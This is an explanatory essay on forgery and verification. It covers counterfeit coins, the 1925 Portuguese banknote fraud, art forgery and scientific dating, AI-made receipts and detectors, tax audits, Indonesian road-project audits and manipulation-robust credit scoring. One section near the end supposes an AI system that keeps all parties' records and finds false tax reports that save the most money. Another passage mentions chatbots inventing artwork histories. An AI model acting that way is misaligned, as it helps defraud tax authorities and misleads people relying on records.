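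This can be consistent with Quercioli and Smith's model, even though they predict that counterfeiters leave the smallest denominations alone. In the model, the smallest denomination worth faking is *L*/*x*, the penalty divided by the number of fakes. With a penalty of 10,000, that threshold is 5 for a run of 2,000 fakes and 0.50 for a run of 20,000, so a £1 coin becomes a reasonable target for anyone who can strike and spend coins in bulk. People also have little reason to check a single coin. The 3 per cent is not directly comparable with the rates for banknotes, because it is the share of fakes among coins in use, whereas the banknote figures count fakes removed during the year. Part of the gap may therefore come from fake coins staying in circulation for years.

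A 12-sided £1 coin replaced the round one in 2017. The features listed by The Royal Mint (2017) include two metals in contrasting colours, tiny lettering, and an image that changes from a "£" to a "1" with the angle of view. The coin also has a consistent electromagnetic signature that lets machines recognise it, and a "high security feature" that remains undisclosed. Withdrawing the old coin probably mattered as much as the new design, because a counterfeiter can keep making the easier coin as long as shops accept both. The Royal Mint's *Counterfeit one pound coins* gives 28 March 2017 as the date the new coin entered circulation and 15 October as the date the round pound stopped being legal tender. That left a little over six months to spend fakes of the old design.

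### The Portuguese banknote crisis of 1925

All these defences make it expensive to imitate a note. In 1924 Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman in jail for embezzlement and illicit arms dealing, worked out a way to get genuine ones. According to *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004), Reis had noticed that the Bank of Portugal had issued far more notes than the law allowed, some of them printed in secret according to a former prime minister. He had also noticed that the bank had no department that checked for duplicate serial numbers. An unrecorded order for notes would therefore look like normal business, and nobody was likely to notice the duplicates.

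After leaving prison, Reis forged contracts in which the Bank authorised a large issue of notes for a loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. A Dutch associate, Karel Marang, took the contracts to the London printers Waterlow and Sons on 4 December 1924. Waterlow had printed the Bank's 500-escudo notes, each worth about £5, and still held the plates.

Waterlow tried to verify the order. Papers Past's *A Colossal Fraud*, a 1939 newspaper account, reports that the firm's agent in Lisbon advised extreme caution and said that the Bank had no right to issue notes for the colonies. Marang answered that only a few of the Bank's directors knew of the deal, so all letters to the Bank had to go through him. Waterlow sent only one letter directly. The Bank said it never arrived, but Waterlow received a forged reply. When the firm asked for the governor's personal approval, Reis forged it. The secrecy,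 which might have aroused suspicion, gave the conspirators control of the only channel through which Waterlow could have checked their story.

Waterlow delivered 200,000 notes in February and March 1925 and another 380,000 between August and November. Reis hired freelance currency dealers to buy foreign money with them. His helpers also deposited notes in suburban bank branches and withdrew genuine ones from the same banks' head offices. The notes matched genuine ones in paper, ink and engraving, and when one suspicious bank manager sent a note to the Bank of Portugal, it replied that the note was perfectly good.

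Reis then tried to take control of the Bank of Portugal, which alone could start proceedings against people who counterfeited its notes. It was a private company with shares on the Lisbon stock exchange. Reis founded his own bank in June 1925 and began buying the Bank of Portugal's shares. By early November he had 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed for control.

The fraud came to light because of Reis's conduct, not a flaw in the notes. From 23 November the newspaper *O Século* asked how his new bank could make enormous loans without taking deposits, and suggested that German interests were behind it. The articles prompted an inspection, and a counterfeiting expert found notes with duplicate serial numbers, because Waterlow had reused numbers from the genuine issue. Even the Bank could hardly tell the two sets apart, so it withdrew every 500-escudo note of that design and, until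 26 December, exchanged nearly all of them, whether genuine or not.

Wigan estimates that Reis put 100 million escudos into circulation, equal to 0.88 per cent of Portugal's GDP and 5.9 per cent of its base money (cash plus bank reserves). *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925* (Bull, 1997) gives a higher figure, 16.5 per cent of the notes in circulation, which fits if it counts all 580,000 notes that Waterlow delivered. The army overthrew the government in May 1926. Wigan argues that the scandal contributed to the coup by destroying confidence in the republic, although historians disagree about how much it mattered.

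The Bank of Portugal sued Waterlow, which replied that the Bank had lost only paper and ink. A majority in the House of Lords disagreed, because the Bank gave up real purchasing power with each replacement note, and awarded it £610,392. The mistake cost Waterlow almost 70 times as much as the paper and ink, yet the firm had relied on letters carried by the customer's own representative.

A forger who copies a note has to pay to reproduce each of its security features, but if there are other ways to obtain a convincing note, only the cost of the cheapest one matters. If copying a note costs £1 million and forging an order to its printer costs £1,000, faking the note costs £1,000, and a better hologram doesn't change that. Similarly, an art forger can plant false provenance records in an archive instead of painting better, and a thief can steal a signing key instead of breaking the cryptography.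 Waterlow could have protected the escudo better by calling the Bank of Portugal's governor directly, on a number that Marang had not supplied, than by making any improvement to the engraving.

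## Forged paintings, diaries and archives

Unlike a counterfeiter of recent banknotes, someone forging a seventeenth-century painting has to imitate three centuries of ageing, which takes more than skill with a brush. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren found ways to imitate much of that ageing. He scraped the paint off old canvases and used pigments that Vermeer would have known. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, so he mixed the pigments with a synthetic resin that hardened in an oven, then rolled the canvas to crack the surface. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared *The Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum acquired it.

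After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer to Hermann Göring. He confessed that he had painted it, along with *Emmaus* and several others, and painted one more in custody to show that he could. A court convicted him in 1947, and he died soon afterwards. A few critics continued to insist that *Emmaus* was genuine.

### The lead in white paint

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967), in *Dating and Authenticating Works of Art by Measurement of Natural Alpha Emitters*, described a test that could settle such disputes. It dates white lead, a pigment artists have used for centuries. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a chain of elements that includes radium-226 and, later, lead-210. In the ore, lead-210 decays as fast as the radium replaces it. Smelting removes most of the radium, but the lead-210 stays with the ordinary lead. With most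 of its supply gone, the lead-210 halves every 22 years until it reaches the level the remaining radium can maintain. New white lead therefore usually has much more lead-210 than radium, while in white lead several centuries old the two are about equal.

Let P be the activity of lead-210 in the paint today and R that of radium, both in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. If P₀ was the lead-210 activity at smelting, *t* years ago, then

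P − R = (P₀ − R) × 2^(−*t*/22).

In 1968 Keisch published measurements of van Meegeren's paintings. For *Emmaus*, P was 8.5 and R was 0.8, an excess of 7.7. If Vermeer had painted it 300 years earlier, 13.6 half-lives would have passed, and the original excess would have been about 12,700 times larger, or 98,000. The highest starting levels that Keisch and colleagues had found in their samples were around 200. If the lead was smelted in the 1930s, the starting level would have been about 21, close to the most common value in their samples, 16. The same test showed that a fake Frans Hals, pictured on the cover of a United States Atomic Energy Commission booklet, was no more than 50 years old.

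The test can distinguish old lead from modern lead but cannot give a precise date, because ores differ widely in uranium and smelters differed in how much radium they removed. It is also better at exposing a forgery than at proving a painting genuine. Keisch and colleagues give the example of an imaginary painting with a lead-210 level of 1.5 and a radium level of 1.4. The odds are more than 100 to 1 against it being painted after 1900, but only about 3 to 1 against it being painted after the early nineteenth century. A Victorian copy might therefore pass, and a copy by one of Vermeer's contemporaries certainly would.

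Other ingredients in the paint can distort the result. Mixing in 10 per cent gypsum cut the apparent radium to about a quarter, which can make old paint look modern, while some mineral pigments are radioactive enough to make modern paint look old. A forger could also make white lead from old metal. Keisch and colleagues found no excess lead-210 in a sixteenth-century English pipe, so white lead made from such a pipe would presumably pass as old too.

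### Carbon from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons tests nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air by the mid-1960s. Flax takes in carbon as it grows, so linseed oil pressed in those years contains more carbon-14 than any earlier oil. Hendriks and colleagues used this to test a painting that carried the date 1866 (*Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, 2019). They took one fibre of canvas and a chip of paint weighing less than 200 micrograms. Carbon-14 levels varied so much between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s that the canvas could have come from any time in that period (Lopatka, *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art*). The oil in the paint dated from after 1950. The forger, Robert Trotter, had put modern paint on an old canvas, so a test of the canvas alone would have supported the false date.

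A canvas younger than a painting's claimed date can rule out that date, provided the analyst allows for the several years that usually pass between the flax harvest and the finished painting. Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues (2019) studied this lag in *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas*. A canvas of the right age proves little, and dating the oil that binds the pigment gives a date closer to when the work was painted. However, the oil may not have survived, and later varnish or retouching can contaminate it, according to *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating of paintings*.

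A normal carbon-14 level does not prove that a painting is old. A forger could use oil from before the nuclear tests, and van Meegeren painted his forgeries before the tests began. The method is also becoming less useful against new forgeries. Burning fossil fuel releases carbon that contains no carbon-14, and the level in the northern hemisphere's air has fallen to roughly what it was before the tests, so oil pressed today no longer stands out as Trotter's did.

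### Beltracchi's tube of white

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi had less ageing to imitate, because he mostly forged painters of the early twentieth century. In 2006 a Cologne auction house sold his *Red Picture with Horses* for nearly €2.9 million as a 1914 work by the expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. The buyer commissioned a laboratory analysis, which found titanium white, a pigment that artists could not buy until around 1920. By his own account, Beltracchi normally mixed his own white from zinc, but this time he had used a ready-made tube whose label did not mention titanium.

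Beltracchi had taken as much care over the history of his pictures as over the paint. He glued false collectors' labels to the backs, and his wife Helene posed as her own grandmother in an old-looking photograph, with the forgeries on the wall behind her. In 2011 a court sentenced him to six years in prison. If he had used zinc white as usual, the analysis would have found nothing wrong with the white. That result would not have shown that Campendonk painted the picture, because zinc white was on sale in 1914 and still is.

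### When the reference material is forged

Handwriting experts need a sample they know to be genuine, whereas analysts can date lead without trusting the seller. In 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had Hitler's diaries, for which it had paid about 9 million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written all of them. Stern had consulted handwriting experts before publishing, but some of the documents they received for comparison came from the collection of Gerd Heidemann, the reporter who had obtained the diaries. Kujau had forged those too, so the experts were correct when they concluded that the same person had written both.

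More samples from the same collection would only have made the handwriting experts more confident. Laboratory tests exposed the Hitler diaries as forgeries within about two weeks of their announcement, because the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war.

John Drewe corrupted the reference material on a larger scale. From the mid-1980s the English painter John Myatt made about 200 pictures in the styles of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists, and Drewe sold them as originals. Drewe gave the Tate Gallery £20,000 and gained access to its archive. He planted false letters and receipts there and in other collections, and added photographs of Myatt's paintings to their old exhibition catalogues. A buyer who checked a picture's provenance, the record of its past owners, would find what looked like independent confirmation.

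A laboratory could easily have identified the paintings as fakes, because Myatt used household emulsion paint mixed with lubricating jelly, but buyers who were satisfied with the paperwork had little reason to order a test. Drewe's former partner eventually took some of his papers to the police, and in 1999 a court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison. Archivists then had to work out which of their records they could still trust.

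Waterlow had made a similar mistake when it checked the Portuguese banknote order through the customer's own representative. Archives can guard against forgery by recording who handles each file and by comparing their catalogues with copies held elsewhere, since a forger would have to alter every copy. Some checks of this kind succeed. *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* (Pryor, 2026) reports the sentencing of Andrew Crowley, who had tried to sell statues through Sotheby's with forged provenance documents.

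### Receipts, bank statements and identity papers

AI has made such documents much easier to forge. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fraudulent documents it caught in 2024. They made up about 14 per cent in September 2025 (ICAEW, *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, 2025) and 71 per cent of flagged fraudulent claims by mid-May 2026 (TechFinitive, *Real vs fake receipts*). Gaetano (2026) writes in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that people had mostly used templates from dubious websites before that. AppZen's figures exclude fakes its software missed, and part of the rise may come from better detection.

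The value of *c* from the first section is now close to zero, so faking is worthwhile even when the gain is small. TechFinitive puts the median AI-made receipt at about $32, low enough that many companies approve the claim without anyone looking at it.

Inspecting an image by eye would not help much in spotting a forgery. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people without forensic training real photographs of the kind submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, mixed with AI-made copies. The participants did worst on real receipts and lists, wrongly calling 51.3 per cent of them fake. Four general-purpose AI models from late 2025 never called a real photograph fake, but they accepted most of the fakes. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six specialised detectors on photographed documents such as receipts and tickets.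 When each detector was set to accept 95 per cent of genuine images, the best one caught 59 per cent of the AI-made documents. Detection is difficult partly because documents have large blank areas, which give a detector little to analyse. Training on documents only partly solved the problem.

| Who judged | What they judged | Genuine items called fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Tan and colleagues) | All evidence photographs | 36% | 65% |
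| Lay people | Receipts and lists | 51% | 71% |
| Four general AI models | All evidence photographs | 0% | 44% |
| Four general AI models | Images from the hardest generator | 0% | 6% |
| Six specialised detectors (Fu and colleagues) | Photographed documents | 5% (set in advance) | 5% to 59% |

False alarms matter because most receipts are genuine. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 receipts are AI-made. At the rates for receipts, lay reviewers would catch 14 of the fakes and reject 503 genuine ones. A better detector would reduce the number of false alarms but not eliminate them. The detector in *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) was 95.77 per cent accurate on images from GPT Image 2, an OpenAI model whose pictures have few of the flaws that older detectors rely on. If it did as well on receipts, and errors were equally common among real and fake ones, it would catch 19 fakes and wrongly flag 41 genuine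 receipts. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports an investigator's concern that people now dismiss real footage in insurance claims as AI-made.

Experienced reviewers may do no better when a forger edits a genuine file instead of generating a picture. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 real bank statements, tax forms and payslips, but not the amounts. Three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting reviewed the edited documents without knowing that anyone had altered them. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6 per cent) cited a real sign of forgery, which was always a mismatch, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Several comments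 about odd-looking backgrounds referred to features of the genuine statements.

The editing software had left those mismatches by accident, and the reviewers found nothing in the 31 files without one. A more careful forger would presumably remove them all. The 10.6 per cent is a rough guide at best, because the study was small, included no unaltered files, and came from Scam.ai, a company whose business is detecting fakes.

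Physical identity documents have been harder to forge than pictures of them. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could copy the look of an identity document but not the structural and forensic details that specialists check. The study dates from January, before GPT Image 2, and those details protect only receivers who check them. A company that accepts a phone photograph of a passport never handles the paper or the hologram. High scores in the laboratory may not carry over to such settings either, a difference that the survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) calls a "Reality Gap".

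The evidence on provenance letters is still anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that fraudsters were using chatbots to write invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity for art. In *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*, Wilkins describes an insurance claim in which an adjuster received dozens of convincing certificates for a collection of paintings and grew suspicious only because of clues in the files' metadata. Some false records involved no fraud, because the owners had asked a chatbot to trace a work's history and it had made one up.

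### Who gains from time

A forger has to choose every material before the sale, while museums can test the object again whenever someone invents a new method. *X-ray computed tomography for non-invasive dendrochronology reveals a concealed double panelling* describes how a scan revealed hidden construction in an oil sketch from Rubens's studio nearly 400 years after it was made. Researchers can also repeat old work as long as the object survives. Between 2022 and 2024, a team in the Netherlands re-examined two portraits of the young Rembrandt, painted on wooden panels, that others had studied around 1999. If each decade brings a test with a 20 per cent chance of exposing a given forgery, and the tests fail independently, the forgery has about a one in three chance of going undetected for 50 years.

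Late detection deters forgers less than these odds suggest, because a forger can spend the money long before anyone invents the test. Van Meegeren had been dead for two decades when Keisch measured the lead in his paint. Later buyers and historians gain more from the retest than the original victim does.

Some evidence also fades. By 2100 the excess lead-210 in *Emmaus* will have fallen from 7.7 to about 0.1, which is within the measurement error in Keisch and colleagues' worked examples. Analysts could then no longer use this test to tell van Meegeren's lead from Vermeer's. Restorers add new material in the meantime, and many tests use up a little of the object.

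A digital document offers much less to retest. A forger who submits an AI-made picture takes some risk, because someone can run a better detector on the stored image years later. But the forger can easily try it against today's detectors first and generate another version if it fails. An edited PDF can be even safer for the forger, because with enough care it can be identical, bit for bit, to the file that the bank would have produced for a real customer. No future method could tell the two apart. By contrast, a painter in 1937 could not buy new lead that had already decayed for 300 years.

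Receivers of digital documents therefore have to look for evidence outside the file. This can come from a camera that signs its photographs or from whoever issued the document. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking a screenshot of a payment against the ledger and a notice with the institution that sent it. Employers can match receipts to card transactions, and the paper company Sofidel ended reimbursement claims by giving its staff prepaid cards. All these checks fail if the claimant can alter the issuer's records, as Drewe did once he had access to the archives.

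## Tax returns in Denmark and road projects in Indonesia

Checking a claim against someone else's records costs money, and a tax office that receives millions of returns cannot check them all. Economists call the problem of deciding when to pay for a check "costly state verification". The name comes from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In its model, one party knows how much a project has earned and the other must pay to find out.

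If the payment depended on an unchecked report, the informed party would always report whatever made the payment lowest. The payment must therefore be a fixed amount when there is no check, and a check follows only when the informed party reports earning too little to pay that amount. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender usually doesn't inspect the borrower's books unless the borrower defaults. Insurance with a deductible also works this way, since small losses lead to no claim and no investigation.

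### Which claims to check

Suppose a firm's project earns either 100 or 40, with equal probability. The firm owes its investor 60 if it earns 100 and 20 if it earns 40, and checking the firm's earnings costs the investor 10. Without checks, the firm would always claim to have earned 40. The investor has no reason to check a claim of 100, because the firm gains nothing by exaggerating its earnings. Checking every claim of 40 keeps the firm honest and costs 5 on average, half as much as checking every claim.

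Random checks cost even less. Suppose a firm that lies and gets caught forfeits the whole 100. After a good result, an honest firm keeps 40. A firm that claims 40 instead keeps 80 if the investor does not check and nothing if the investor does. If the investor checks low claims with probability *π*, lying pays only when

80(1 − *π*) > 40,

or when *π* is below one half. Checking half of the low claims is therefore enough, at an average cost of 2.5. Townsend uses a two-outcome example to show that random checks can beat certain ones, and adds that their frequency could fall almost to zero if the punishment were terrible enough.

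For a tax office, a return that declares little income is the equivalent of a low claim. But in Townsend's model, a check always reveals the truth and there is no auditor to bribe.

### Income that employers and banks report

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half and left the other half alone. The random selection made the audited group representative, unlike the suspicious returns that tax offices normally pick, which reveal little about how much everyone else evades. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

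The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3 per cent for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports to the tax office, and at 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so these rates imply that people evaded tax on about 2 per cent overall. The gap is similar in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service estimated evasion at 56 per cent for income on which it receives little or no information from third parties and at less than 5 per cent for income on which it receives a lot, according to Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*.

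Nobody randomised which income third parties report, so part of the gap could come from differences between people. For example, those who want to evade tax may prefer to work for themselves. An experiment in Chile, which Kleven, Kreiner and Saez also describe, helps to rule out such differences as the whole explanation. Randomly assigned audit threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller report than on other transactions, which suggests that double reporting was already deterring evasion.

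### Why collusion breaks down

An employer and a worker could defeat the comparison by reporting the same false wage, but their interests conflict. A firm subtracts wages from its taxable profit. If it reports a wage of 100 as 60, its taxable profit rises by 40, so the firm pays tax on the 40 instead of the worker. If the tax rate is the same on wages and profits, the two together save nothing. This conflict deters collusion only if the tax office can see the firm's sales and purchases. A firm that hides some of its sales can under-report wages too, and share the savings with its workers.

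Kleven, Kreiner and Saez show that if everybody in such a firm could commit to silence, the firm would report no income at all and pay no tax. In practice somebody may reveal the true books after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake. If each of *N* employees does so with probability *ε*, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*.

With *ε* at 1 per cent, the chance of exposure is about 10 per cent for a firm of 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500. If the fine is half the evaded tax, evasion pays when the chance of exposure is below two thirds, as it is in firms with up to 109 employees. A modest fine and very few audits can therefore deter evasion in a large firm. Random audits of Danish firms did find less evasion in those with more employees.

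Governments can also give people who know about evasion a reason to reveal it. The United States pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the tax recovered in large cases. Japan lets workers who lose their jobs claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid their social security contributions, so a claim can expose the employer.

The formula depends on how many people know the true books, which may be far fewer than work at the firm. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez suggest that large companies evade tax on profits this way, through illegal shelters that only a few key accountants understand. Those few can save the company a great deal of tax, and each adds only a little to the risk.

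### Holes in the road

Third-party records gave much less protection in Indonesia's village road projects, where officials could get suppliers to inflate receipts in return for a share of the money. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The projects cost about $8,900 on average. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project and read out the results at a public meeting.

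Every village had to account for exactly the money it had received, so a village that stole a quarter of it reported the same total as one that stole nothing. The auditors therefore could not pick out suspicious totals the way Townsend's investor picks out low claims. To estimate independently what each village had spent, Olken sent engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in each road and measured the sand, rocks and gravel in them. They used these measurements and the road's length and width to estimate how much material the village had used. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers what they had earned. Missing spending was the difference between the village's reported costs and the costs estimated from this evidence.

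Some sand blows off the truck even on an honest project. To allow for such losses, Olken's team built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material and measured them the same way. The villagers did not learn of the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived, so nobody could build a road to suit it.

In villages without the extra audits, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main road items was missing. Knowing that an audit was certain reduced this to 19.2 per cent. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest could be due to chance. Officials had exaggerated quantities rather than prices, which are easier for an outsider to check. The engineers finished measuring before the final round of audits, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the rest. The threat of an audit,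 rather than any correction by the auditors, therefore probably reduced theft.

### Villagers as witnesses

Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the projects. Officials had to explain their spending at village meetings, but in Java it is rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head could choose to invite only supporters. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. In another third, the team also included an anonymous comment form with each invitation and read out a summary of the replies.

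| Change in monitoring | Missing from main road items | Missing from materials | Missing from unskilled wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% | 24.0% → 16.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% |
| Invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% | 36.9% → 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 20.9% → 18.0% | 36.9% → 26.7% |

The starting levels differ because the audit and invitation experiments overlapped. Only two of the nine changes, the audits' effect on the main items and the invitations' effect on wages, are statistically significant, and only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence for the audits' effect is somewhat stronger when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts.

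The invitations seem to have reduced the theft of wages because workers had a personal stake in that money. A common trick was to persuade villagers to work unpaid and then bill the project for their labour. Workers who discovered this at a meeting could demand their money. A thinner layer of gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain. Total losses hardly changed because materials made up most of the cost of a road.

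The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schools did, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. It did not fall when the forms were handed out by neighbourhood heads, who were affiliated with the village government whose officials the forms were meant to check. The heads apparently favoured people who already approved of the project, since the replies were more positive even though more money was missing.

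### What the auditors could not stop

Almost a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. The detection probability *p* in the condition for profitable faking depends on both whether an audit takes place and what it can prove. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but most of the findings were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without written bids. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious but does not prove theft.

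Penalties were also weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and were more likely to have to return money in public or lose an election. Olken estimates that in audited villages whose heads faced re-election within two years, only about 6 per cent of spending was missing. Heads with more to lose seem to have responded more strongly to the same audit.

The auditors could have taken bribes. Olken found that villages with better administrative ratings from the auditors had less money missing, so bribes alone did not determine the ratings. But this was a single round of audits, and regular contact with auditors might make bribery easier. Olken suggests rotating auditors often to prevent this.

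Auditors can become unreliable even without a bribe if their income depends on the firms they inspect. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the market for audits so that auditors had a reason to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

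Cheating can also move to something that nobody checks. The Indonesian auditors looked at the accounts and the road but not at who had worked on it. The project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Olken found no similar increase for people with many other social ties, which points towards favouritism rather than a wish for workers the officials could trust. Tax offices have the same problem. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite a study from Ecuador which found that third-party reports are less effective when taxpayers can make up the difference on items that are harder to verify.

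Despite these limits, the audits probably paid for themselves. Each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the reduction for much less money, which is consistent with Townsend's argument for random checks.

### When one system keeps everyone's records

A single AI system could come to keep a firm's books, prepare its employees' tax returns and handle the records of its bank and suppliers. The effect on third-party reporting can be inferred from Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's model, which assumes that each employee independently reveals the truth or stays silent. With 500 employees and a 1 per cent chance (*ε*) that each reveals the truth, a fraud almost certainly comes to light. If all 500 know only what the system shows them, they amount to one witness. If that witness is no more likely than an employee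 to reveal the truth, the chance of exposure falls to 1 per cent. The tax office would still receive matching reports from many parties, but a match would no longer be good evidence, because the same false entry could appear in all of them.

Automation could weaken the protection even if people continued to see the true books. Some frauds are exposed because an employee sends the wrong file to a tax inspector, and a capable system would make fewer such mistakes. If *ε* fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance of exposure in a firm of 500 would drop from more than 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. With a fine of half the evaded tax, evasion would remain profitable until about 11,000 people knew the secret. The conflict of interest between employer and worker would also matter less, since a system acting for both could find the pair of reports that saves the most tax and divide the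 savings between them.

Some independent checks would remain. A worker who looks at her tax return can compare the wage on it with the pay she agreed to. Firms and banks could use systems from different suppliers, although this would help less if the systems shared an underlying model and made the same errors. A tax office with direct access to a system that recorded every payment truthfully might even be better off than it is now, because a firm would find it harder to keep a second set of books.

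Physical checks such as Olken's core samples would still work, because they measure the gravel rather than the paperwork. But someone independent of the system would have to choose where to dig and record what they found.

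## A scoring rule in Kenya that anticipates manipulation

Audits and core samples catch cheating after it has happened. Another approach is to design the indicator so that people don't benefit from gaming it. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting or altering what it measures.

Suppose five people share an office and each reports a preferred temperature. They really prefer 17, 18, 19, 22 and 24 degrees, and each wants the thermostat as close to their own preference as possible. If the office uses the mean, honest reports give 20, but the person who prefers 22 can raise the mean to 22 by reporting 32. If the office uses the median, or middle report, honest reports give 19. The two people who prefer warmer air can't gain by misreporting, because any report above 19 leaves the median at 19 and any report below 19 lowers it. The same reasoning applies in reverse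 to the two who prefer cooler air, and the fifth person already has the temperature they want. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting, unless someone can vote under several names.

This doesn't carry over to a lender who scores borrowers on their behaviour. An office worker wants a particular temperature, but every borrower wants a higher score. If the score rewards phone calls, borrowers will find it worthwhile to make at least a few extra, because the first ones cost almost nothing. Any rule that takes behaviour into account therefore gives someone a reason to change theirs.

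Economists can often get round such problems with the revelation principle. If people would lie under some rule, the designer can write a new rule that makes the same adjustment for them, so they have no reason to lie. But faking behaviour takes effort, and that effort may be what separates good borrowers from bad ones. If a lender credited everyone with 30 extra calls, borrowers would no longer have to make those calls, and the lender could lose a way to tell them apart.

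Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The designer tries to announce the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded to it. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed that no known method can find a near-optimal rule efficiently in general, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), who review this work in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, knew of no earlier study that had tried such a rule on real people.

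### Paying people for how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that analyse an applicant's phone use to decide how much to lend. Some borrowers game these apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. In some weeks the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

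The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. In the model, moving a behaviour away from its natural level costs *c*/2 times the square of the change, so someone who earns *β* for each extra unit shifts it by *β*/*c*. The estimated *c* was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a payment of one cent per unit would lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Ease of shifting behaviour also varied between people, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

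Suppose that texts and calls predict income equally well in past data, and a lender adds one cent to the score for each. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the lender could subtract 29 cents from every score. But if one person finds gaming the score twice as easy as another, the first might send 38 extra texts and make 2.8 extra calls, while the second sends 19 and makes 1.4. If they had the same income, their scores would still differ by 19 cents because of texts and by 1.4 cents because of calls. The lender should therefore put less weight on texts than on calls, even though both predicted income equally well.

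In the Kenyan data, measures that predict well are often easy to change. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), average battery level is among the best predictors of income or intelligence and also among the easiest to change.

An ordinary predictive rule uses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule uses the weights that will fit best after people have changed their behaviour in response to them. Both rules used at most three behaviours. For income, the ordinary rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text and added 0.625 cents for each call. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text but still added 0.542 cents for each call.

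### What happened when participants saw the rule

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person the ordinary or the robust rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed it. People who were shown their rule saw the payment for each behaviour and could use sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the traits it predicted.

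| Error per person and week | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody games the rule | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted, if people see the rule and game it | $7.78 | $4.02 |
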